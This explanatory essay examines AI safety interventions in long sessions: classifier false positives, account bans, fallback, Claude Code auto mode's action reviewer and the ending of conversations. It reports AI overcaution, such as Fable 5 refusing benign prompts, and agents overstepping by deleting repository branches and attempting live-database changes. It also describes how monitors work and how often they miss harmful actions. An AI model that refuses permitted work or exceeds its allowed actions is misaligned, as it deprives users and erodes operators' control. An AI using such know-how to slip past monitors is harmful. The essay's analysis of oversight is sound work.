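# Safety interventions in long AI sessions: what they destroy, what can be undone, and how to weigh the loss

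## What a long session contains and how a safety system can interrupt it

A session is one continuous interaction with an AI system. It can be a five-minute chat, or a run of hours or days in which an agent (an AI system that edits files, runs commands and browses the web) works on a job with occasional instructions from a person. A session's accumulated context is the messages, files, tool results, decisions and saved notes that build up as it goes on and that later turns depend on.

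The companies that offer such systems also check them for misuse. Safety classifiers do much of this checking. They are separate automated models that read inputs, outputs or proposed actions and flag those that may be harmful. The provider can then end the session, decline one request, remove part of the content, pass the conversation to a weaker model or stop a single action. Any of these may prevent real harm, but it also disrupts the user's work, sometimes because of a false positive, where the user has done nothing wrong. A false positive in an empty chat wastes a minute, but one that comes ten hours into a job can ruin a day's work, depending on what the provider does next and whether anyone can undo it.

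### A developer at turn 140

In a hypothetical session, a developer has spent ten hours working with a coding agent on a hospital's patient-record software. She has reached turn 140, where a turn is one prompt from her plus everything the agent does in reply. The agent has rewritten dozens of files, run commands that changed the layout of a test database, and given side tasks to subagents, which are other instances of the model that it directs. Many things she settled in conversation are not recorded in any file, such as why the allergy module has to load before the prescriptions module.

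Then she notices that the login code may let staff on one ward open another ward's records. She asks the agent to write a working attack against the test system so she can confirm the flaw before fixing it. A classifier flags the request.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, draws this distinction in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Any user may review code for security and look for vulnerabilities in their own source, but classifiers may interrupt exploit validation, the step of showing that a flaw really works. The classifier in the example therefore worked as designed, but the flag is still a false positive because her use is legitimate. Someone who had stolen the hospital's code could have typed the same words. Her firm can apply to Anthropic for looser classifiers, but the company aims to answer within seven business days, so applying won't help her tonight.

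### The layers of a session

What she stands to lose comes in layers, and a response that spares one layer may destroy another.

The visible transcript is the exchange as it appears on the developer's screen. In *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 wrote that users affected by a reported wave of OpenAI account closures were most troubled by losing prompts buried in their chat logs, the context of half-finished projects, and material they owed to clients. Keeping a copy of the transcript protects against this loss. Without one, the developer can ask her questions again, but she will not remember all 139, and the model will not give the same answers.

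The context that the model reads differs from the conversation the developer sees. At every turn the software sends the model this context, which Anthropic's *Context windows* likens to a "working memory". It includes the operator's standing instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results, and on many current Claude models it can hold up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The software may start condensing the context long before it reaches that limit. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a procedure that replaces older turns with a summary. The developer may then be able to scroll up and read all of turn 12, while the model has only a sentence about it, or nothing.

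Part of the context never reaches her screen. Claude models may reason before they answer, and Anthropic gives that reasoning to API customers, whose own programs call the model, only in encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next request. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its newest models accept a block only with the unaltered messages that preceded it. If those messages have changed, the request fails, unless the customer has opted to have the block dropped instead. Reasoning from an unlinked account is also dropped, so someone who moves a saved session to a new account keeps the messages but loses the reasoning. Anthropic says the next response is then slower and uses more tokens, so the model can probably work out much of the reasoning again from the messages. If the messages are gone too, the model has only the files to work from.

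Files and outside systems remain after the conversation ends. The hospital's code is still on the developer's disk, possibly in the middle of a change that no longer compiles, and the question is whether she can restore a working version. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, captures the files it edits before each user prompt, keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent of these checkpoints, and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. At turn 140, she could therefore restore her files to a state no earlier than roughly turn 41. Rewinding also doesn't undo changes the agent made through shell commands, or most edits by subagents, so the changes to her test database would remain. Anthropic advises users to keep permanent history in a version control system such as Git. A developer who has done so can rebuild this layer better than any other, but cannot count on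 that if she has let the agent send messages or change a live system.

Saved memory is the information the system carries from one session to the next, such as that she works in Python or that the hospital forbids real patient data in tests. Without it, every new session starts blank. She can re-enter the facts, but only those she knows the system had stored.

The account holds most of the remaining layers, so losing it removes several at once. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) relayed unverified complaints that users lost access to saved chats and memories along with their accounts. Anthropic lets people with banned personal accounts log in to export their data, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. Users can consult a full export as an archive, but turning it back into a working session takes effort.

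With some providers, the account also gives access to services unrelated to AI. In November 2026, Google's anti-hijacking system disabled the account of a developer who was trying to use the company's coding app. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, attributed the outcry to the fear that one automated flag can lock a person out of mail, photos, stored files and every service that accepts a Google login. Google called the suspension a mistake unrelated to AI use. It said it normally responds to misuse of its AI products by giving a warning and then disabling only the product concerned.

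### Where the decision to intervene comes from

Sometimes the model itself, rather than a separate system, declines a request because of its training, and its refusal arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes this from a classifier's stop signal. After a stop signal, refusals continue until the customer removes or rewords the turn that caused it, or clears the history.

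An input classifier runs before the model answers. The checks described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including memory, files, search results and material from connected services, so text the user never typed can trigger them. This is awkward in a long session, because an old log file or a flagged question stays in the history and the classifier checks it again on the next turn.

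Other classifiers read the answer while the model is writing it. A 2025 paper, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison on his weblog, describes output classifiers that reassess the whole reply at each new token and can halt it immediately. The user may be left with half an answer. In *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic tells its customers to discard such partial answers. A later Anthropic design screens all traffic with a probe that needs little computing power. The probe reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier. OpenAI may hold back a reply until a further check has finished. According to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of such a check does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

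The provider can also examine an agent's proposed action before it runs. The older approach was to ask the person to approve each action, but people stopped paying attention. Claude Code users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a second model decides whether to approve each action. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic designed auto mode after incidents in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a remote code repository, and another attempted changes to a live database. A separate probe scans what the agent reads for planted instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in an update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that these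 checks would become the default in most of its apps on several paid plans. Cursor, which also makes coding tools, has built a similar reviewer and compares it to a dial rather than a switch.

Finally, the provider can monitor the whole account over days or weeks. Under the scheme that OpenAI introduced with its GPT-5 model, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach a high risk threshold gets errors and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. This monitoring can pick up a pattern that no single message would reveal. It is also the least precise intervention, whereas an action check stops one identifiable command before it has done anything. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm with more than 60 Claude accounts. The notice, reproduced in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down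 Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, referred to "a high volume of signals" that staff had reviewed. It did not identify a message or a rule, and the firm's technology chief, Pato Molina, later wrote that it had apparently been a false positive.

### Five families of response

Hard termination ends the conversation or closes the account, so the user can't continue the session. A soft refusal declines all or part of one request but leaves the session open. Partial redaction removes or rewrites only the offending part of an input, an output or the history. Fallback has a less capable model answer the flagged request in the same conversation. A related method runs a slower check that delays the answer. Blocking an action stops one step that an agent proposes and lets it look for another way. For steps the agent has already taken, the remedy is rollback, which returns to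 an earlier saved state.

The same flag can lead to different ones of these interventions, depending on the product and its settings. When Anthropic's cyber classifier stops a request to one of its Opus 5 models in the chat app, the app switches to an older model by default. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses until the user makes an edit. Through the API, the default is a refusal. The user loses something different in each case, even when the classifier is the same.

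### What "reversible" means

An intervention is reversible if someone can undo it with acceptable effort, expense and delay. Providers and users can easily mean different things by that, so it helps to ask who can undo each intervention, how quickly, with how much effort or expense, and what stays lost even then.

A switch to a weaker model does well on the first two. The user can reselect the stronger model from a menu within seconds, though the switch may happen again while the flagged request remains in the conversation. A measure described in OpenAI's documentation is near the other end. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can label each of their end users with a code, and after a high-confidence violation OpenAI blocks that code from its models. The company states that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

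Account bans fall somewhere between, and how quickly they are reversed varies widely. Belo regained access after 15 hours, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). A security researcher whom OpenAI had banned for reverse engineering waited 11 days for an apology and a working account, according to 机器之心. Google restored the disabled account within a day, but Sharma pointed out that its owner had a viral post and a direct line to someone at Google DeepMind, while most people have only the appeal form. Some appeals do succeed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026.

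People tend to overlook the last question once an account is restored. Even if the developer got everything back after 11 days, her colleagues would have changed the code that the session was about, and the hospital might have run with an unfixed security hole in its login that whole time.

### Three kinds of collateral damage

Collateral damage is the loss that an intervention causes beyond the harm it targets. The clearest example is the loss to a user whom the system has wrongly flagged, like the developer. Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that benign cybersecurity work can trigger the cyber category, and that beneficial work in the life sciences can also be flagged.

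A correct flag can also do damage, because the rest of the session may be almost entirely harmless. If the request at turn 140 really had been malicious, the other 139 turns would still be ordinary work on patient records, and a hospital would still be waiting for the result. Unattended runs of Claude Code have a smaller version of this problem. Anthropic's software terminates the process after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in all, because nobody is there to consult. Even if every block was right, any harmless tasks left on the list stop too.

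An interruption can also affect people who had no part in the session but share an account or an organisation with someone who did. At Belo, more than 60 people lost their conversation histories and their connections to other tools for most of a day. According to Anthropic's help pages, a member in good standing whose organisation is on hold can use a button to request a review. How far the damage spreads depends partly on how the customer has built its system. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business labels its users individually, an end user whose suspicious activity passes a threshold can lose access after human review and warnings. If the business does not label them, the whole organisation may lose access for a time, so a few questions like the developer's could cut off colleagues who have never seen the hospital's code.

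## How false alarms add up as a session grows

By turn 140, the developer's agent has taken far more than 140 actions, because one prompt from her can set off dozens of commands. A classifier may check many of these commands before they run. Even if it is almost always right about a single command, it will probably be wrong at least once in a ten-hour job.

### The chance of at least one false alarm

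Let f be the classifier's false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless items that it flags. It then passes a harmless item with probability 1 − f. If the checks are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next, it passes n harmless items in a row with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

Anthropic measured f for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode by testing it on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions (a tool call is one command, web request or similar step). The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls. At that rate, the probability that it passes 50 harmless calls in a row is 0.996^50, or about 82%, so about 18% of 50-check sessions would contain a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm reaches one half by the 173rd check. The table gives the same calculation for other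 rates and session lengths.

| False-positive rate per check | 50 checks | 250 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 0.06% | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 0.005% | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

The bottom row is roughly the false-alarm rate a provider would need for 95% of harmless 1,000-check sessions to run without a false alarm. Setting (1 − f)^1000 equal to 0.95 gives an f of about 0.005%, or one false alarm in about 20,000 checks. The false-alarm rate of auto mode's classifier would have to fall by a factor of nearly 80 to reach that level.

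The classifier gets its false-alarm rate down to 0.4% only by checking in two stages. The first is a fast filter, which Anthropic tuned to err on the side of blocking. It flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and on its own would have interrupted half of all sessions by the eighth check. A slower stage then reasons about the flagged calls and clears most of the false alarms, but it also clears some dangerous calls. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the filter alone missed 6.6%, while the two stages together missed 17%. A provider that loosens a classifier to avoid interrupting long sessions should expect more of these misses.

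In auto mode, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so n may be far smaller than the number of tool calls. But other classifiers may also be checking the session's inputs and outputs, each with its own error rate. The 0.4% figure for f rests on only about 40 wrong blocks, all from people who work at an AI company.

A false alarm doesn't have to do much harm. In auto mode, it usually causes one retry. Anthropic concedes that even a 0.4% false positive rate would be a serious problem for long tasks if every false positive ended the session.

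### Why false alarms cluster

The formula assumes that each check is independent of the others, but real checks are not, because classifiers reread the history. An item that set off a false alarm at turn 12 can do so again at every later turn until somebody removes it.

The risk of false alarms also depends on the subject of the work. it-daily's *False Positives* relayed developers' reports that words such as "unsafe", "vulnerable" or "hook" in a prompt or project file could make Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model released in June 2026, refuse or hand over to an older model. People who write C, C++ and Rust seemed to be affected most. "Unsafe" is an ordinary keyword in Rust, so a Rust programmer could run into the problem all day, while a colleague who writes marketing copy might never see it.

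Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at the causes more systematically in *StepGuard*. They trained a small classifier, also called StepGuard, to check an agent's tool calls before they run and to audit finished jobs. They then sorted by hand the 307 false positives it produced on their benchmarks. Benign uses of sensitive tools accounted for 43.6%. The tools they treat as highly sensitive include payment services, code repositories and the command line. In another 25.7%, the context contained something suspicious that the agent had handled safely, and in 20.8%, the classifier mistook sloppy work, such as inefficient planning, for danger.

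Both of the larger groups tend to last as long as the job. A developer who needs the command line needs it all day. Suspicious text also stays in the history after the agent has dealt with it. In one benchmark case, a user asked for a trading signal on Tesla shares, but the message also contained an order to publish a false allegation of fraud. The agent ignored the order and published the real signal. StepGuard classified that case correctly but wrongly flagged 79 others of the same general type. In a long session, a mistake like that could recur at every later step.

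These percentages are shares of StepGuard's errors, so they don't measure how often it errs. To measure that, the researchers checked 100 recorded agent runs by hand. StepGuard flagged 24% of the 50 safe runs, which is its false-positive rate per run. This is far higher than auto mode's 0.4% per tool call, but a run contains many steps, and half of the safe runs included a failed attack, which made them harder to judge than ordinary work.

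Rereading adds the most false alarms when an item is borderline. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how Cursor runs its reviewer repeatedly on the same test case to look for "flapping", such as a case that passes six times and fails four. Suppose a log file has a 40% chance of setting off an alarm each time a classifier reads it. After five readings, the chance of at least one alarm is 92%.

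Clustering concentrates false alarms in fewer sessions. In an invented example, each session has 250 harmless checks and the overall false-positive rate is 0.4%, so the average session has one false alarm. If the alarms are independent, 63% of sessions have at least one, and those sessions average 1.6. If instead nine sessions in ten never set off the classifier and the tenth sets it off on 4% of checks, the overall rate and the average per session stay the same, but only 10% of sessions have any false alarms, and those sessions average about ten.

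When false alarms cluster, the formula therefore overstates how many users encounter one and understates how badly those users are affected. This matters for any rule that counts alarms, such as auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row or twenty in total. If each check independently had a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a run of 1,000 checks would have roughly a 1 in 16,000 chance of three in a row and practically no chance of reaching twenty. But an agent that keeps retrying one harmless command in slightly different forms could get three in a row within a minute.

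### Interruptions in everyday use

Companies that publish figures for whole sessions usually count all interventions, right or wrong. At Gusto, a payroll software firm that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 have included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful "without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure doesn't show that, because it doesn't separate correct denials from mistaken ones. If each check had an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, false alarms alone would produce the 10% figure in sessions of about 26 checks. If Gusto's sessions typically have many more checks than that, either its false alarm rate is below 0.4% or its false alarms are concentrated in fewer sessions.

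Cursor's figures have the same limitation. Its reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. If blocks were independent and each one interrupted the user, two reviewed actions per chat would be enough to pass 7%. Gomes and McPeak explain that few actions need review and that the agent can often find another approach after a block without interrupting the user. They also report that some enterprise customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. To test the reviewer, Cursor labelled 6,122 actions from its own developers' sessions. This kind of data can be used to calculate a real false-positive rate, but Gomes and McPeak don't report one.

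Benchmarks are of limited help here because their tasks are short. In AgentDojo, one of the environments Zheng and colleagues used, StepGuard made an average of 4.22 checks per task. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per check, fewer than 2% of such tasks would have a false alarm. The agent completed about the same share of harmless tasks there with StepGuard as without it (90.7% against 89.7%). In AgentDyn, where the workflows are longer, the share fell from 73.3% without StepGuard to 66.7% with it. Compounding false alarms may partly explain the drop, though the two environments differ in other ways.

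The formula also assumes that f stays the same throughout the session. Anthropic found that auto mode's block rate on dangerous commands held steady as sessions got longer, which is somewhat reassuring, but it didn't report a matching figure for harmless commands.

### Why most flagged sessions are harmless

The arithmetic so far has assumed that every session is innocent. A provider sees both innocent and harmful sessions, and has to decide what to do about a flag without knowing which kind it came from.

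Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful sessions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they assume a reasonably accurate classifier. Out of a million sessions, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flagged sessions are therefore harmful. If the provider ended every flagged session, it would end about 111 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

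Catching more harmful sessions would barely make the flags more accurate. Harmless sessions are so much more numerous that even a classifier that caught all 100 harmful ones would be wrong about 99% of the sessions it flagged. Removing false alarms would help far more. If a second check cleared 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the correct flags, about 14% of the remaining flagged sessions would be harmful. Auto mode's slower stage performs roughly that well on single tool calls.

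The assumed 1% false-alarm rate is also per session, which is hard to achieve when sessions are long. If each check independently has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a harmless session exceeds 1% by the third check.

Flags would be more reliable if a higher share of sessions were harmful to begin with. Among accounts that a provider already has good reason to suspect, that share might be one in 20, and the same classifier would then be right about 83% of its flags. A flag that is weak evidence of harmful intent in an ordinary session can therefore be strong evidence on an account with previous flags.

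### Claude Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted a high false-positive rate for Fable 5. It judged the model capable enough to help with serious cyberattacks or biological weapons, and chose to release it early with broad classifiers rather than wait for precise ones. At the launch on 9 June 2026, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

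That figure is the average number of interventions per session, including correct ones, across sessions of every length and subject. A biologist could run into the classifiers every day without changing the average much. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported complaints the day after launch that harmless questions were being blocked. According to Silicon Canals, the model could not explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without falling back to an older model. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, later wrote that some users' sessions had stopped mid-task.

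Complaints cannot establish a false alarm rate, because a model with many users will draw plenty of them even if it rarely errs. A benchmark gives a firmer number. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reported that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many disciplines. This is a rate per question. Someone running a test has no harmful purpose, so nearly all of these refusals are false positives, although the exam contains far more advanced science than most people's chats.

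Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin". A wider margin makes it harder for a disguised request to get past the classifiers. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch.

The same announcement introduced a stricter cyber classifier, after Amazon researchers had found a way around the old one. The new classifier blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but flags benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. A spokesperson had already warned Fortune (2026) that false positives might rise as the company adapted its classifiers to new threats. Therefore, f can rise halfway through a developer's long project even though nothing about her work has changed.

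The false-alarm rate can also go down. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described an update on 7 August that cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's testing. The launch version had blocked almost all biology queries. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, described benign uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data. After the update, questions about symptoms or lab results mostly got through, but queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

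The 85% is a fall in interventions, and Anthropic did not say how many there had been. Anthropic verified that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research requests. If so, most of the fallbacks that disappeared were false alarms, and so were well over half of all fallbacks in the launch version, as one would expect from the base rates.

A cut of that size would lower auto mode's false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 0.06% per check, but 45% of 1,000-check sessions would still have at least one false alarm.

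Comparisons between models also depend on what a company counts as a false positive. In its documentation for Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and defines them as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". That definition excludes the flag at turn 140, which the developer would certainly count.

One published comparison measures lost work, which avoids the problem of definition. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers to vetted users with looser safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) pointed out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of multi-step work on the command line, and that Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The share of tasks with a false alarm may have been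 higher, since an agent can sometimes finish a task after one.

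## Ending the conversation or closing the account

A false alarm that causes one retry in auto mode can destroy the whole session when the provider responds with hard termination. A provider can end a single conversation, withdraw a model from a customer, or close the whole account. Ending one conversation does the least damage, but it stops very little misuse because the user can immediately open another chat. Closing the account is harder to get around, but the user can lose everything stored there.

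### When Claude ends a chat

Since August 2025, some of Anthropic's models have been able to end conversations in the company's consumer chat apps. *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* (Mousicos, 2025) covered the launch on 18 August, when the feature was limited to Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

Anthropic directs Claude to end a chat only when the user explicitly asks or, as a last resort, when several attempts to redirect the user have failed and a productive exchange no longer seems possible. In Anthropic's example of a user asking to end the chat, Claude first explains that the chat will close permanently and waits for the user to confirm. Claude should never end a chat when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or other people.

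The company expects the vast majority of users never to encounter the feature, even if they discuss highly controversial subjects. A reporter for The Decoder tried to trigger it, but the model kept chatting (*Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*). This was only one attempt, but it suggests that a few unpleasant messages don't trigger the feature.

Anthropic built this safeguard mainly to protect the model, whereas most safeguards protect people. It was part of the company's research on AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that people could harm. Anthropic says it is "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models. Before releasing Opus 4, it ran a preliminary welfare assessment, in which the model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and a pattern of "apparent distress" when real users sought harmful content. In simulated conversations,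 the model tended to end harmful exchanges when it could, mostly after users ignored repeated refusals and kept asking for things like sexual content involving minors or help with large-scale violence.

None of this proves that the model feels anything, since training can produce a strong aversion to harmful requests with or without any experience. Anthropic doesn't claim proof, but argues that a precaution with few downsides is worth taking in case model welfare is possible. That argument works only as long as users lose little when a chat ends.

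When Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it but can start a new one immediately, and the account's other conversations are unaffected. With long conversations in mind, Anthropic also lets users go back to an earlier message, edit it and resend it, which creates a new branch of the ended chat. If Claude closed a chat at turn 140, the user could return to turn 139, reword the message and carry on with nearly all of the history intact. The user can therefore undo most of the loss within seconds and without help, and only the part of the exchange after the edited message stays lost.

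An abusive user can also branch the conversation. The feature is meant to let the model leave an unpleasant exchange, though, and a user who branches still has to abandon the messages that led to the ending. Branching would be a more serious weakness if Anthropic had built the feature to keep dangerous people away from the model.

### What survives an ended coding session

Claude Code has a counterpart called EndConversation. Anthropic lets Claude use it only when a user's sustained abuse continues after failed attempts to redirect them and a clear warning, or when a user asks to end the session and confirms it. Swearing, general frustration and a task that goes badly don't qualify. Neither do requests for harmful content, which Claude declines while leaving the session open. So the developer who asked for a working attack on the hospital's test system could not lose her session this way,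 even if Claude took her for a criminal.

If she somehow set it off, the session would lock. New prompts and most commands would return a notice that Claude had ended the conversation. Only five commands would still run: those for clearing the session, resuming one, getting help, leaving the program and sending feedback. She couldn't rewind to an earlier prompt, and resuming the ended session wouldn't help, because Claude Code records the ending in the transcript and restores the lock.

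Her work would mostly survive. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result in a plain text file on the user's machine. Her code would still be on her disk, and project instructions and saved memory would carry over to the next session. But she would lose the context the model was working from. She could have the model read the old transcript in a new session, but ten hours of messages and command output might not fit in its context window, and she would have to pick out the decisions that still mattered.

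Users cannot turn the tool off with permission rules while any other tool remains available. Anthropic defends this by arguing that the tool only ends the conversation, without reading or changing any files, and that such a safeguard is useless if the session can disable it. The second argument is convincing. The first is true but omits that ending a session halfway through a large change can leave the developer with code that no longer compiles.

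The restrictions on where the tool runs matter more for long jobs. In September 2026, Anthropic offered it only in interactive terminal sessions, with Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and later models of those families. It was not available in unattended runs or in sessions through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms, and subagents never get it. The tool therefore can't end an unattended overnight job. If Claude ends an interactive session and a script later tries to resume it, the script receives an error, which distinguishes the ended session from a finished job.

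### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft had tried a much blunter way of ending conversations two and a half years earlier. In February 2023 it released a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine. When the chatbot was just over a week old, Prakash (2023) wrote in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* that users already found it "a bit moody". Microsoft's blog series *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, and users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or not in the tone Microsoft wanted.

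On 17 February, Microsoft capped Bing chats at five turns per session and 50 turns per day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the old context had to be cleared "so the model won't get confused". Microsoft ended every conversation that reached the limit, without using a classifier to detect which ones were going wrong.

Microsoft justified the cap by pointing out that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Few people would therefore notice the cap, but all of the harm fell on that minority, who had the most accumulated context to lose. A 140-turn job like the developer's would have taken 28 sessions over three days, each starting with no memory of the one before.

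Five days after its previous update, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that many users wanted longer chats back, and attributed the original problem to "a handful of cases". By the end of March, the limits were 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

One advantage of a fixed limit over a classifier is that users can plan for it. Someone who knows that the context will disappear after turn five can copy out whatever she needs at turn four, whereas a developer whose session ends at turn 140 because of a false positive has no warning.

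### Withdrawing a model

Instead of closing an account, a provider can remove its access to one or more models. OpenAI does this in its API for models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for grading dangerous capabilities. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may revoke access for seven days, during which the customer's requests to those models return an error. A customer who thinks the decision is wrong and needs access sooner can contact support.

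The number of people who lose access depends heavily on whether the business has given each end user an identifier. Suppose a business has 1,000 end users, all harmless, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold in a given month. With identifiers, one person a month loses access on average. Without them, if one person's activity can trip the threshold for everyone, there is about a 63% chance that all 1,000 lose access that month.

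OpenAI mentions human review and warnings only when it describes revoking an individual's access. A business without identifiers may therefore face a broader penalty with fewer promised checks. The company acknowledges that it is still calibrating its systems and that they may flag legitimate security research, though it expects the safeguards to affect only a small part of its traffic.

OpenAI does not keep requests from customers who have an arrangement called zero data retention. It applies additional checks to their individual requests, and an error can arrive in the middle of a reply. This is probably because OpenAI has less stored traffic to examine later, so it has to act at the time.

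Revoking access to a model usually leaves the accumulated context intact. A customer whose own program stores the conversation still has all the messages and files, and could send them to a different model, including one from another company. The replacement may be worse at the job, and it won't be able to use the first model's encrypted reasoning. But a long session can resume after seven days without its model if nothing else has changed, so temporary revocation is much easier to recover from than the block on individual identifiers that OpenAI says it can't lift.

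### Account bans in numbers

Anthropic is unusually open about how many accounts it closes. Its figures for two consecutive half-years, published in January and July 2026, allow some simple comparisons.

| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Overturned bans | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
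| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold. Overturned bans grew about 25-fold, to an average of more than 230 a day, so an appeal became about three times as likely to succeed.

Neither of the last two rows gives Anthropic's error rate, so they don't support a claim that the company got 0.37% or 10.6% of its bans wrong.

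The 0.37% figure counts every unappealed ban as correct, and more than 96% of bans went unappealed. Many of the users who didn't appeal presumably knew they had broken the rules, or had set up accounts they expected to lose. Others may have been innocent but either never found the appeal form or decided it was easier to switch to a competitor.

The 10.6% figure covers only people who chose to appeal. People whom Anthropic banned by mistake have more reason to appeal, which pushes the figure above the true share of mistaken bans. But spammers have nothing to lose by appealing, which pushes it down. Reviewers can also make mistakes, and they may occasionally give a second chance to someone who did break the rules.

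Timing also makes both figures less precise. Reviewers may decide a June appeal in July, and a pending appeal counts in the total but not among the successes. Anthropic says on its help page that replies are taking longer than normal, so many appeals may be pending.

The number of mistaken bans in the first half of 2026 was around 42,000 if Anthropic was right about everyone who didn't appeal, but around 1.2 million if those people were as likely to be innocent as those who appealed successfully.

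The false-positive rate is the number of mistaken bans divided by the number of harmless accounts, so even an exact count of mistaken bans is not enough to calculate it. If there were 100 million harmless accounts (an invented number), 42,000 mistaken bans would mean a false-positive rate of 0.04%.

The total also includes very different cases. Anthropic bans people for repeatedly violating its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, or breaking its terms of service. A student in an unsupported country may have used Claude only for homework. Banning her would follow the company's rules but wouldn't prevent a cyberattack.

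The threefold rise in successful appeals could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people. It could equally mean that reviewers became more lenient or worked through old cases. Anthropic could find out by having staff recheck a random sample of all bans, so that the result wouldn't depend on who had appealed. If they found 20 mistakes in 1,000 bans, the estimated error rate would be 2%.

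### Notice, appeal and export

Some users get a warning before they lose an account. Anthropic warns people when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, and a user who disagrees can reply by email. For API customers, the warnings depend on violations across the entire account, so a few end users can trigger a warning for a whole business. But Anthropic lists warnings alongside suspension and termination as actions it may take, and does not promise that a warning will always come first.

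After a ban, the user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, so someone who signs in through Google could be unable to appeal if they have lost their Google account too. The Safeguards team can investigate once the user appeals, but Anthropic sets no deadline for an answer.

Banned users can reach the data export from the same screen as the appeal form, without contacting the company. For someone with months of notes in old chats, this is probably the most valuable protection, because it works even if the appeal fails. However, Anthropic may restrict the export for some violations. A provider has good reason not to return instructions for making a weapon, but if the restrictions are tighter for more serious accusations, an innocent user wrongly flagged in one of the most serious categories could lose both the account and the record of their work.

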